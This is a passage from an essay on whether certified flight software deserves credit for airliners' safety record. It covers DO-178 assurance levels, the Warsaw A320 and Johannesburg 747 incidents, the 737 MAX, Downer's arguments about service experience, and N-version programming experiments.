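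The corrections also came quickly. Regulators issued the first emergency directive 28 days after the upset near Perth in 2005 and 29 days after the JetBlue flight in 2025. By comparison, the deadline for airlines to install enhanced terrain warnings was more than nine years after the Cali crash. Software is easy to change once somebody knows what to change, and both times regulators could order airlines to return to a version that was already available. But they had to do this because a later version had exposed a weakness that an earlier one had suppressed or avoided. People who want to make a technology safe by repeated correction have to allow for corrections and improvements that make it less safe.

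The lessons did not prevent similar trouble elsewhere, either. Mallory Graydon, a NASA researcher, groups the 2005 and 2008 upsets together as cases in which software mishandled a fault in another part of the aircraft. *Safety expertise matters more than you might think* (Graydon, 2023) adds a 2020 case in which an A330's rudder oscillated at touchdown and all three primary flight computers shut down. Each computer had a main and a monitoring channel, and there were three so that at least one would survive, but the same voting logic disabled them all. The JetBlue event may also belong in this group if corrupted data turns out to be the cause. The industry has corrected these flaws one at a time, and new ones of the same general type have continued to appear.

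The cases also contain evidence for prior assurance. A comparison in the 777's flight computer limited the false accelerations, and the A320's autopilot corrected the pitch-down within seconds. Engineers had designed both safeguards before these aircraft entered service, without a crash to prompt them. In *A small taste of what we're up against* (2018), a reply to Daniels, the software engineer Martyn Thomas counts this investment in resilience against individual failures among the reasons flight software is a special case. A technology without such protection would have had fewer chances to learn from incidents, because more of them would have been disasters.

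Nobody can say how much of the clean record comes from the corrections. If the A330's algorithm had not been changed after 2008, another pitch-down might have happened near the ground, or might never have happened at all. Graydon thinks that DO-178C "might not be infallible, but it works … for now", and that engineers learn from problems, including some that cause no accident and some that never become public. The public record therefore probably understates how much correction there has been. Regulators publish their directives, but a manufacturer can find a flaw and remove it in the next version without telling outsiders.

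### Faults in the code itself

Crashes are too rare to measure the quality of flight software, so it would help to know how many mistakes remain in certified programs. Very little evidence on this is public. The best known comes from the C-130J, a military transport made by Lockheed. Engineers examined its flight software by static analysis, which means inspecting code with tools without running it, and Andy German published the results in 2003.

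Daniels reports that the number of anomalies varied greatly with the programming language. C did worst, with consistently high rates. SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada designed to make programs easier to analyse, did best, but still had a consistent one anomaly per 250 lines of code, equivalent to 400 in a program of 100,000 lines.

An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous, however. Static analysis can flag a calculation whose result the program never uses, which only wastes a little time. It can also flag a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, which might be serious or might never matter, depending on when that part of the program runs. Estimating risk from a count of anomalies requires working out what each one could do to the aircraft and how often the necessary conditions would arise. Many airliners run software written in C, according to Daniels, and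 these airliners are included in the crash-free record, so most anomalies evidently do not bring down aircraft.

A low count would not prove a program safe, either. Static analysis would not have flagged the imaginary fuel program for pumping fuel into a leaking tank. The software on Qantas flight 72 followed its algorithm, which was flawed.

German also found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B software, although one would hope for fewer anomalies at level A, the stricter level. There are innocent explanations. Under DO-178B, the edition then in force, level A added only one objective to level B, along with more independent checking, and the extra work may remove kinds of mistake that static analysis doesn't detect. Different teams presumably wrote the programs, and the level A programs may have had harder jobs to do. The extra work may also increase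 confidence in the code rather than improve it, as Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the later DO-178C suggests. Data from one aircraft can't settle the question, but the finding doesn't support the assumption that each level is measurably safer than the one below.

### Daniels's experiment

Daniels complains mainly that nobody outside the industry can check such assumptions. When he wrote in 2014, DO-178B was 22 years old, and no public data showed what defect rate level A achieved, whether the levels differed, or how much any single objective contributed. Rushby had the same difficulty. He found some of the flaws in the incident reports so egregious that he wondered how they got through the process. But companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates.

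People who want to reduce costs argue that some of the standard's objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right. But Daniels warns that if nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could stop doing something that matters and find out through an accident.

He thought the ideal remedy would be a study of how software developed under DO-178B had performed in service, but he doubted that companies would release the data, or that the data even existed. He therefore proposed an experiment that would not need their help. Researchers would take an existing open-source program, such as CUnit, which programmers use to test their own code, or OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. One team would verify it to level D. A second team would verify it to level C, then do the additional work for level B and finally for level A. To see what each level adds, the researchers would record the defects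 found and the effort spent at each step.

The results would be most useful in the dispute about costs. If moving from level B to level A took months and uncovered nothing, the people who want to drop objectives would have a stronger argument. But with only one team at each starting point, a difference between levels D and C might reflect the teams' skill, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several teams and programs.

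A harder problem is that DO-178C's tests come from written requirements, and much open-source software has none that are detailed enough. The teams would probably have to derive requirements from the code, which would copy the code's mistakes into them. The experiment would also measure only how well the standard finds defects in a finished program, though the standard may also prevent defects by making developers decide in detail what a program should do before they write it. Finally, neither CUnit nor OpenSSL controls an aircraft, so to tell which defects would have endangered one, researchers would still need the service histories that Daniels did not expect to get.

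## Software that met its requirements and still contributed to accidents

A program is correct if it does what its requirements specify, but it is fit for use only if those requirements are adequate for safety. An implementation error makes the software depart from its requirements, as when a programmer types "less than" where the requirement has "greater than". If an engineer forgets that fuel tanks can leak, the result is a requirement error, a mistake or gap in the requirements that remains even when the code implements them correctly. DO-178C targets implementation errors and leaves most requirement errors to the engineers who design and assess the whole aircraft.

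### What the incident reports reveal

Rushby concluded that "essentially all" flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels writes that in most of the incidents on Ladkin's public list, the software met requirements that proved unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen, and that very few seem to have happened because software failed to meet its requirements. Graydon agrees that software in accidents has usually followed its specification, and adds that when the specification is wrong, the mistake often concerns how to handle a fault elsewhere in the aircraft.

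All three rely heavily on the same published investigations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Rushby also mentions anecdotal evidence, but outsiders seldom hear about coding mistakes that a company fixes before they affect a flight. The anomalies in the C-130J's code suggest that coding mistakes do survive in flight software.

The sample is also small, as Daniels listed 15 incidents in 2011. Even if all 15 came from requirement errors, programming errors might still cause one such incident in ten. At that rate, a sample of 15 would include none caused by programming errors about a fifth of the time.

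However, it is hard to see why investigators would overlook programming errors in particular. A coding mistake that threw an airliner about would lead to an inquiry, just as a bad requirement would. Rushby's finding is therefore fairly good evidence about which failures have endangered passengers, but much weaker evidence about how many mistakes remain in the code.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The captain in command and one passenger died.

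An airliner slows down after landing with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be very dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the A320's computers kept them locked until there was evidence that the aircraft had landed.

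*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes when the aircraft's ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes could operate. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. The reversers required both shock absorbers to be compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

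Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower had out-of-date weather data and reported a wind that amounted to a slight headwind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. At 50 feet it was flying at 159 knots, compared with a normal speed of about 130 for its weight. The pilot held the right wing low against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

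| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear compressed |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear on the ground |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear compressed |
| 11 | 1,680 | Ground spoilers fully up |
| About 13 | About 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
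| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The crew believed the aircraft was firmly on the ground, and the pilot was already pressing the brakes. But the left shock absorber did not compress for nine seconds, during which the aircraft used up 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway.

Clive Leyman, a visiting professor at City University in London who once had connections with Airbus, analysed why the delay was so long in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He calculated that at 152 knots, roughly the aircraft's speed when its right wheels touched, the wings were still holding up about 51 of its 59 tonnes. That left about 7 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took more than 12. The wheels did not meet the other condition either, which Leyman thinks was because the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water instead of turning. The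 computers therefore kept the spoilers down, although raising them would have destroyed the lift that was keeping weight off the wheels.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the main cause. The crew could have abandoned the landing when they saw how fast they were going and how much runway they had used. The Commission added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the manual did not explain how much a higher speed increases the landing distance.

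Leyman's figures support both criticisms. If the computers had enabled the brakes, spoilers and reversers as soon as one main leg and the nose wheel were down, with everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, just before the end. It would have stopped after 2,700 metres if the approach had been no more than 20 knots too fast. Leyman also found that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed crews to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3. Whether the requirement was adequate therefore depended partly on the approach speeds the airline allowed.

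The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency control that would work the spoilers and reversers even when the computers' conditions were not met. Regulators required a different change. In August 1996, the Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave operators of French-registered aircraft a year to activate a function that raises the spoilers partway when only one main leg is compressed. This reduces lift, which helps the other leg compress. In the United States, the FAA followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), which estimated the cost at $1,020 per aircraft, mostly for rewiring, and set a deadline five and a half years after the Warsaw crash. Neither directive mentions the crash, but both give strong crosswinds and contaminated runways as the reason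 for the change.

### A take-off from Johannesburg

On 11 May 2009, a Boeing 747-400 with 283 people aboard was accelerating for take-off from Johannesburg when some of the flaps on the front edges of its wings retracted. These flaps, also called slats, provide extra lift at low speed.

Boeing had a good reason to make some of the 747's flaps retract automatically after landing, but not during take-off. When the pilot selects reverse thrust, engine exhaust strikes these flaps and wears them out, so all 747s retract them when the pilot moves the reverse thrust handle. Boeing made the 747-400 also retract them on a signal that the reversers on both inner engines, or on both outer engines, had unlocked.

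The South African Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing B747-400, G-BYGA, Group 'A' Leading edge slats retracted on take-off roll* (2010) describes a takeoff during which a warning came on at 126 knots that the thrust reverser on one inner engine was moving. The same warning came on for the other inner engine at 160 knots. Neither reverser had deployed, but the flap controller had received both signals while the aircraft was still on the ground, so the leading-edge flaps began to retract about a second before the aircraft reached the speed at which the crew were due to raise the nose.

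The aircraft was four feet above the ground when the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, began to warn of a stall. The first officer, who was flying, recognised the buffeting from his experience of aerobatics and kept the aircraft just above the ground while the captain called out the height. The flaps began to extend again at 56 feet, once the aircraft's systems registered that it was in the air. The crew did not know the flaps had retracted, because the only sign was a faint change of colour on a display. They returned to Johannesburg and landed without injuries or damage.

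The flap controller had worked as designed. The airline's engineers concluded that the reversers were also set normally for flight, but had settled towards the back of their permitted range, where high engine power was enough to trigger the warnings. Three reverser sensors were outside the settings in the maintenance manual, but in a direction that should have delayed a warning. It is reasonable to warn about a reverser that has shifted slightly, and to retract the flaps when the reversers open after landing. The danger came from connecting the two, because a false warning could then retract the flaps during take-off. The South African investigators say that nobody had identified this possibility when Boeing amended the logic.

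Another crew had earlier abandoned a take-off because objects left near the throttles pushed against a reverse thrust lever and made the flaps retract. In 1997 Boeing told airlines to alter the switches in the levers, and the FAA made the change compulsory. The aircraft at Johannesburg had the altered switches, but they dealt only with accidental movement of the lever, and signals from the reversers could still retract the flaps. After the 2009 incident, Boeing told airlines to disconnect those signals on 747-400s with Rolls-Royce engines. The investigators wanted the industry to re-examine all software logic changed since an aircraft's original certification, in case it contained other hidden combinations.

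### The 737 MAX and the meaning of "software accident"

Requirement errors also contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Boeing had added a software function called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The software had worked as specified, but the specification let it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Boeing later changed the software to compare the aircraft's two sensors.

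Some people call these software accidents because software gave the fatal commands and a different program would have prevented the crashes. Others say the failure was in the system's design and safety assessment. In their view, programmers could have checked the code for another year and found nothing wrong, because it matched its requirements. They can also point out that the aircraft at Warsaw would still have run off the runway if Airbus had built the same rule from switches and relays.

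The relay argument is a good reason not to blame the programmers, but software contributes more than the argument implies. Software makes rules like these easy to add, so modern aircraft have many more of them, and Rushby reports that flight software has historically doubled in size every two years. At Johannesburg, two reasonable rules combined badly, and each new rule creates more combinations to consider.

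The dispute is partly about the word "cause". Leyman uses a US Air Force definition, under which a cause is anything whose correction would have prevented the mishap or reduced the harm. The crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the flooded runway all count as causes of the Warsaw accident under this definition, and Leyman sees no point in singling one out. The software's logic was also a cause in this sense, even though the code was correct.

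The narrower sense of "software accident" helps someone judge whether DO-178C works, because it excludes mistakes the standard was never meant to find. A passenger has more reason to care about the broader sense. Arguments go wrong when they switch between the two. The record is crash-free only in the narrower sense, so it can't support the conclusion that engineers knew beforehand everything the software needed to do.

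### How engineers learn which requirements they need

Implementation errors are easier to search for because engineers can compare the code with its requirements. If a requirement sets the minimum load on each shock absorber at 6,300 kg, a reviewer can look for that number and a tester can try values on either side of it. Rushby judges that DO-178B was effective at removing implementation errors, though at great cost, and Daniels considers its requirements-based testing a strength.

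No comparable document lists everything that can happen to an aircraft. Engineers look for hazards by working through the design one piece at a time and asking what would happen if each piece malfunctioned. Graydon calls this "guided enumeration". It makes them examine the whole design, but they may miss a danger they don't know to look for, so they also use checklists drawn largely from past experience. For example, the industry learned in 1982 that volcanic ash is very bad for jet engines, and in 1988 that engines respond differently to hail than to rain. In 1989 debris from a broken engine disabled all three of a DC-10's hydraulic systems, and analysts now check designs for that weakness. The industry learned the first two of these lessons without any deaths.

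Engineers also foresaw many dangers. They gave the A320's spoilers a lock, for example, because they had considered what would happen if the spoilers deployed in flight. The lock protected the aircraft against that danger but created another that the designers had not foreseen.

Assurance before deployment has thus been strong against implementation errors, but engineers have learned partly from accidents which requirements are needed. Flight software is good evidence that engineers do not need crashes to learn how to write code that meets its requirements, but it gives little reason to doubt that they learn what to require from operating experience.

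### Whether analysis could have found these errors first

Engineers could arguably have found these errors through better analysis, without waiting for accidents. At Warsaw, touching down on one leg was a normal way to land in a crosswind, and the airline's manual allowed the crew to add speed for windshear. Leyman's calculation of the weight on the wheels used ordinary aerodynamics, and a designer could have done it before the A320 first flew. At Johannesburg, somebody only had to ask what would happen if both reverser signals were false during take-off.

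This is easier to say after an accident, when investigators have picked the important combination out of thousands. Engineers do find requirement errors during design, but those errors rarely lead to a public report. The published cases therefore show what analysts missed, and nobody outside the companies knows how many errors they caught.

Rushby proposes using computers to search the combinations. He thinks the model checking that Rockwell Collins applied to software requirements could also help with the requirements for whole systems, which now contain so many cases that they resemble software. Ordinary model checkers need a concrete model with a finite number of states, and early system requirements are too abstract for that. Rushby favours a newer method, infinite bounded model checking. An engineer can leave a quantity such as speed as an unknown number within stated limits, and the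 tool searches for any sequence of events, up to a chosen length, that breaks a safety rule.

For the A320, the rule might be that the spoilers must rise within two seconds whenever the aircraft is on the runway and the crew have selected reverse thrust. A model that included lift, bank and the load on each landing gear leg could have produced something like the Warsaw landing. But if the engineers had defined "on the runway" as "both shock absorbers compressed", the tool would have found nothing wrong, because the model would have contained the designers' mistake. Graydon makes the same objection to simulation, which reproduces only the parts of reality its builders included.

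Rushby also proposes monitors like the one that could have shut off the imaginary airliner's fuel pumps. A monitor would check during flight whether programs were following the aircraft's safety rules, and other systems would ignore the output of any program that broke one. Because the monitor checks directly for danger, it can catch a program that correctly implements a bad requirement.

Monitors also have a mathematical advantage over a second version of the main program, which would tend to fail in the same cases as the first. Rushby and Littlewood showed that the chance of the main program and the monitor both failing on a given occasion is at most the main program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the main program fails once in 100,000 occasions and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, that upper limit is one in 100 million.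 A simple monitor is easier to check, so a low probability of imperfection is more believable.

A monitor might well have helped at Johannesburg. It could have enforced the rule that the flaps never retract during takeoff, and ignoring the command to retract them would have been safe. It would have helped less at Warsaw, where the danger was that the spoilers did not deploy. This type of monitor works by making other systems ignore a program's commands, which does not raise the spoilers when the program has failed to command it.

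Rushby suggests addressing dangerous interactions with a composition framework, an arrangement of computers and data links that lets systems affect each other only through approved connections. It would stop a faulty program from accidentally interfering with another. But the 747's flap controller received the reverser signals through a connection that Boeing had intentionally included, so a framework would have delivered the false signals too. Rushby accepts that engineers using a framework would still have to think of all the right properties and specify them correctly.

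## Other explanations of the record

The programs in the crash-free record went through DO-178C, its predecessors or something comparable. They also ran on duplicated computers, with trained pilots aboard, in aircraft built by a few experienced companies with a great deal to lose. Airliners might have the same record whether the standard worked well or achieved little and the other safeguards made up for it. The sociologist John Downer makes the most developed argument for crediting other factors, though it concerns whole aircraft and only touches on software.

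### Downer's argument

Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that nobody can test a critical system for a billion hours. Regulators instead test components and multiply each component's failure probability by that of its backup, which works only if the two fail independently.

His next premise is that tests and models always differ from real flight, and somebody must judge which differences matter. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, for example, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because frozen ones lose moisture when thawed. Engineers still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Such doubts are harmless for most products, but a billion hours of flying will include some very rare combinations of circumstances, and a small mismatch between the test and reality can cause testers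 to miss one of them.

Manufacturers have sold thousands of near-identical airliners, and these have flown long enough for Downer to conclude that the makers' reliability predictions were about right. This is puzzling because designers look for weaknesses with the same kinds of tests and models that regulators rely on, so they will leave in whatever those tests and models miss. On this reasoning, regulators would be unable to verify a new airliner's reliability, and it would also be lower than its makers claim.

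He resolves the paradox by arguing that the predictions really come from the record of earlier aircraft, not from the tests. In practice, he argues, regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. This works only because manufacturers change their designs very slowly, which he calls design stability. Design stability is enough for predicting reliability, but to improve reliability, engineers must also study failures and refine the design. The lessons tend to be specific, so they stay useful only if the design stays much the same. For instance, two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because stress had concentrated at the corners of their windows, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

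Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defines an "epistemic accident" as one that results from a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. His example is the Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels so that a crack would open a single panel like a flap and let the air out gently. Everyone had good reason to think this would work. Downer expects more such accidents in highly innovative designs, where engineers hold more beliefs that nobody has tested in service.

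Downer considers Concorde the exception that supports his theory. It had a new shape, new materials and twice the speed of other airliners, and it crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which he says made it at least ten times less reliable than conventional aircraft. One crash is weak evidence, though, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for Concorde's true rate runs from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer extends the argument to other technologies and concludes that the success of airliners should make people doubt claims of extreme reliability elsewhere.

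### How well the argument fits software

Downer credits service experience with extreme reliability by ruling out tests and analysis, so he has to show that they cannot *produce* such reliability, not only that they cannot *demonstrate* it. Inferring the first from the second is plausible for a fuselage, which corrodes and cracks in ways that depend on poorly understood physics. It is less plausible for a program, because every copy is identical and none wears out. A team might write a small program with no dangerous faults and be unable to prove that it has none, which is the possibility behind Rushby's "probability of perfection".

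The requirements, however, depend on how sensors fail, how wet runways behave and what pilots do, and engineers are as likely to hold reasonable but false beliefs about these things as about metal. The designers of the A320's spoiler lock held such a belief about what happens during a landing. Downer's argument therefore applies much better to requirement errors than to implementation errors.

His premise that airliners are as reliable as predicted is also weaker for software. Rushby thought the real failure rate of flight software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, a hundred times the target rate for catastrophic failures. If so, part of the paradox disappears, because the software never reached the reliability that seemed to need explaining.

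Downer says little about software in these works. *The Aviation Paradox* uses fly-by-wire to show that manufacturers are slow to adopt new technology. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written after a panel blew out of a Boeing in January 2024, mentions that an obscure combination of inputs might make essential software behave erratically. That describes several incidents well, but it does not explain how service experience on one aircraft would make newly written software on the next one dependable.

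### Backup computers and monitors

A simpler explanation is that certified programs do contain faults, but other equipment usually catches them. The A320 has two types of flight control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with separately written software. If the two channels disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

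In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) accepts that redundancy makes aircraft safer but argues that engineers rely on it too much when they calculate reliability. Some mechanism has to decide which computer has failed, and that mechanism can fail too. Designers can't keep adding backups for it, because another mechanism would have to choose between them. The extra machinery also makes the system harder to understand. In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler (1991) describe an experimental F-16 fighter with three flight control channels. Its developers left the channels unsynchronised because they feared that lightning or interference could otherwise upset all three at once. Most anomalies in its flight tests came from oversights in integrating separately developed systems, and many of those came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels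 and the software that managed the redundancy.

Backups also fail together. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up because its guidance software had generated a number too large for the system to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down within milliseconds for the same reason. Equipment that looks separate can fail together if the same people maintain it. Downer mentions a three-engined Lockheed airliner whose engines all failed because maintenance staff had left the same seals out of each. Separately written programs can likewise fail together if they follow the same mistaken requirement.

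Adding backups can make an aircraft less safe if a failure can spread. Downer imagines an engine that fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can stay in the air on one working engine. An aircraft with two of these engines would be lost on 2.8 per cent of flights and an aircraft with four on 3.9 per cent, because the extra engines would cause more crashes through explosions than they would prevent through backup power. The nearest equivalent in flight software is a computer that sends out false data instead of going silent, as on Qantas flight 72.

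### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If separately written programs failed independently, a majority vote among a few mediocre ones could be extremely reliable. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the mid-1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 versions of a program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, from the same specification and without discussing it with one another. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million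 tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with shared failures. A shared classroom does not explain the overlap, since one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times.

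Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that the programmers had made errors on the same hard parts of the problem, and did not blame the specification.

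Their counts also show roughly how much voting would have helped. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. In a trio chosen at random, at least two programs would have failed on the same test about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about once. Dissimilar programs are therefore well worth having, but a nineteenfold improvement would not turn an ordinary program into one that fails once in a billion hours.

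Students wrote the versions, which were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the ratios could be quite different for flight software. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other people. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show the method never works. The method's supporters attacked them anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some had misdescribed the experiment. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, but the lower cost doesn't make the versions fail independently.

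One detail of the experiment counts against Downer's step from what engineers can know about their software to what they can build. The students estimated that their own programs were 75 to 100 per cent reliable, and most of them had written a program that did better than they predicted. This is limited evidence, because a million tests is far short of a billion hours.

The Boeing 777 and the Airbus A320 allow a rough comparison. The 777, which entered service in 1995, uses three kinds of processor in its primary flight computers, but Boeing compiled their software from the same source code instead of having separate teams write it. No one has traced a crash of either airliner to a coding error in its flight control computers, so separately written programs are evidently not essential.

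### Pilots who can take over

Pilots serve as a backup that doesn't need to be programmed. The crews near Perth in 2005 and at Johannesburg in 2009 both recovered from situations that the designers had not foreseen, which a backup computer usually can't do. Downer quotes a NASA engineer who described the astronaut in a space capsule as a "redundant component" who could take over functions at his discretion.

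However, people are bad at monitoring a system that almost never fails, and when it does fail they have to act under stress with little practice. Downer cites an estimate by American investigators that pilot error starts 43 per cent of fatal commercial jet accidents. That figure doesn't show whether pilots make software failures less deadly, because investigators often have no record of the crashes that crews prevent.

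How much a crew can do depends on which software has failed. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot or ignore a faulty display. On the A320, however, pilots' commands go through the flight control computers, and if all of these failed, the original design left the pilots only the rudder pedals and a wheel for trimming the tail. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had mechanical controls and still could not save them. Pilots probably explain part of why software has caused so few crashes, but they explain less for fly-by-wire systems than for autopilots and instruments.

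### Companies with a lot to lose

Rushby points out that few companies develop aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a tradition of caution. He expects such companies to embrace the purpose of a standard, whereas a newcomer might do only what its text requires. Boeing and Airbus also work closely with their suppliers, so each party is less likely to assume that another has dealt with a danger.

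Regulators rely on this experience too. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the FAA delegates much of the assessment to manufacturers, and argues that the agency partly regulates people instead of the technology. If that is right, a clean record under DO-178C is partly evidence about a few hundred engineers whom the FAA knows and trusts, and a company the FAA doesn't know could meet the same objectives with worse results.

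Aircraft manufacturers have a financial reason to be careful. Martyn Thomas, in his 2018 reply to Daniels, wrote that they have an "existential stake" in avoiding the loss of an airliner. He thought this might be one reason why rigorous software engineering had caught on better in aviation than almost anywhere else, and it made him find it hard to draw wider conclusions from the industry. Downer similarly argues that manufacturers keep their designs stable, putting off innovations that would save fuel, because a reputation for unreliability could ruin them.

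Boeing had the same stake when it designed the 737 MAX. The incentive works slowly, because cutting corners saves money this year, while any resulting accident may happen much later or never. In his essay on the 2024 blowout, Downer argues that reliability depends on judgements that regulators could never fully write down or enforce, so company culture matters a great deal. He thinks Boeing's culture has deteriorated and that the effects will accumulate gradually. A good safety record could therefore outlast the conditions that produced it by many years.

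### A standard that changed with practice

The original DO-178, from 1982, applied stricter guidance to software whose failure would do more harm. DO-178A followed in 1985 and sorted software into three levels. In 1992 DO-178B replaced these with the five levels now in use and organised the guidance around objectives. DO-178C, which the committee finished in December 2011, kept most of those objectives and came with supplements on newer techniques, such as object-oriented programming and formal methods.

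The committees that wrote these editions included manufacturers, regulators and anyone else with an interest, and American law required them to meet in public. Rushby thinks this brought in a wide range of knowledge. He also thinks the process, though slow, can keep up because generations of airliners come 10 or 20 years apart. Methods of writing software change much faster, and he found guidance on programming and testing harder to keep current than guidance on requirements.

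The revisions make it hard to treat the standard and experience as rival explanations. Downer says that aviation became safe by refining a stable design based on experience in service, and the method of writing software may have been refined in a similar way. Each edition of the standard kept most of the previous one and changed what had worked badly. If so, DO-178C reflects thirty years of experience, though mostly from projects and incidents, since there were no crashes of this kind to learn from.

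It is also true that no single edition of DO-178 can explain the whole safety record. The A320 had been flying for four years when DO-178B appeared, so the objectives that people now defend or want to trim cannot explain why the plane's early software did not cause a crash.

### Fly-by-wire as a test

Airbus put new programs between the pilots and the main control surfaces of the A320 in 1988. If software becomes dependable only through service experience with a design that hardly changes, these programs should have contained serious errors, and some aircraft should have crashed before Airbus found the errors.

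Some engineers did expect trouble. Johnson and Butler wrote in 1991 that there were many signs the step had been premature. They quoted Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British authority, which had certified the A320. Perry admitted that the authority could not fully verify that the software had no errors, and called this unsatisfactory but "a fact of life". European newspapers had reported engines that unexpectedly increased power on final approach, wrong altimeter readings, sudden losses of power before landing and steering problems on the ground.

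The A320 also had fatal accidents at Habsheim, Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw between 1988 and 1993, according to a list from the University of Bielefeld. At Habsheim the crew flew past an air show too low and too slowly, and at Balgalore they let the speed drop while the engines idled. Near Strasbourg the crew probably selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, because the same control set both. Warsaw was the landing on which the spoilers stayed down. Investigators did not attribute any of the four accidents to software that failed to meet its requirements. The Boeing 757, which has conventional controls, had no fatal accident until late 1995, after more than twelve years in service.

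The 777 had a much better early safety record than the A320. The first 777 crash was in 2008, when ice blocked the plane's fuel supply on its approach to Heathrow. No passenger died in a 777 crash until 2013, when a crew at San Francisco misunderstood, among other things, what the automatic throttle was doing.

So the new code did not bring down aircraft, but crews got into trouble with new automation whose behaviour they had misjudged. This is roughly what we would expect if assurance beforehand prevents most implementation errors and designers learn from experience how people will use the system. Four accidents are too few to prove this, and pilots also crashed older aircraft by flying too low and too slowly.

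The absence of software crashes is not strong evidence either. Rushby's imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft would fly 1.5 million hours in its first five years. Software that caused an average of one crash every ten million hours would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through those years without a crash, despite being a hundred times worse than the target. The early record rules out very bad software, but it can't distinguish good software from excellent.

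Downer's reply to the whole test is that fly-by-wire was not new. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used it for decades, so air forces, which accept far more risk, had in effect tested it for the airlines. Concorde had also carried passengers with electrically signalled controls since 1976. On the Airbus A310, as Knight and Leveson describe, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on separate processors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could land safely without the system, so it was a sensible place to try the idea.

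This reply has considerable merit, but "decades" overstates the history of digital fly-by-wire. NASA first flew an aircraft with it in 1972, and the F/A-18 fighter entered service with it only in the early 1980s. Concorde's system was analogue, with a mechanical backup, and anyone who presents Concorde as the aircraft that broke with tradition cannot easily also cite it as a precedent. Most importantly, Airbus did not reuse a fighter's software. Its engineers could learn from other aircraft how such systems tend to fail, but they still had to write their own programs and get them right.

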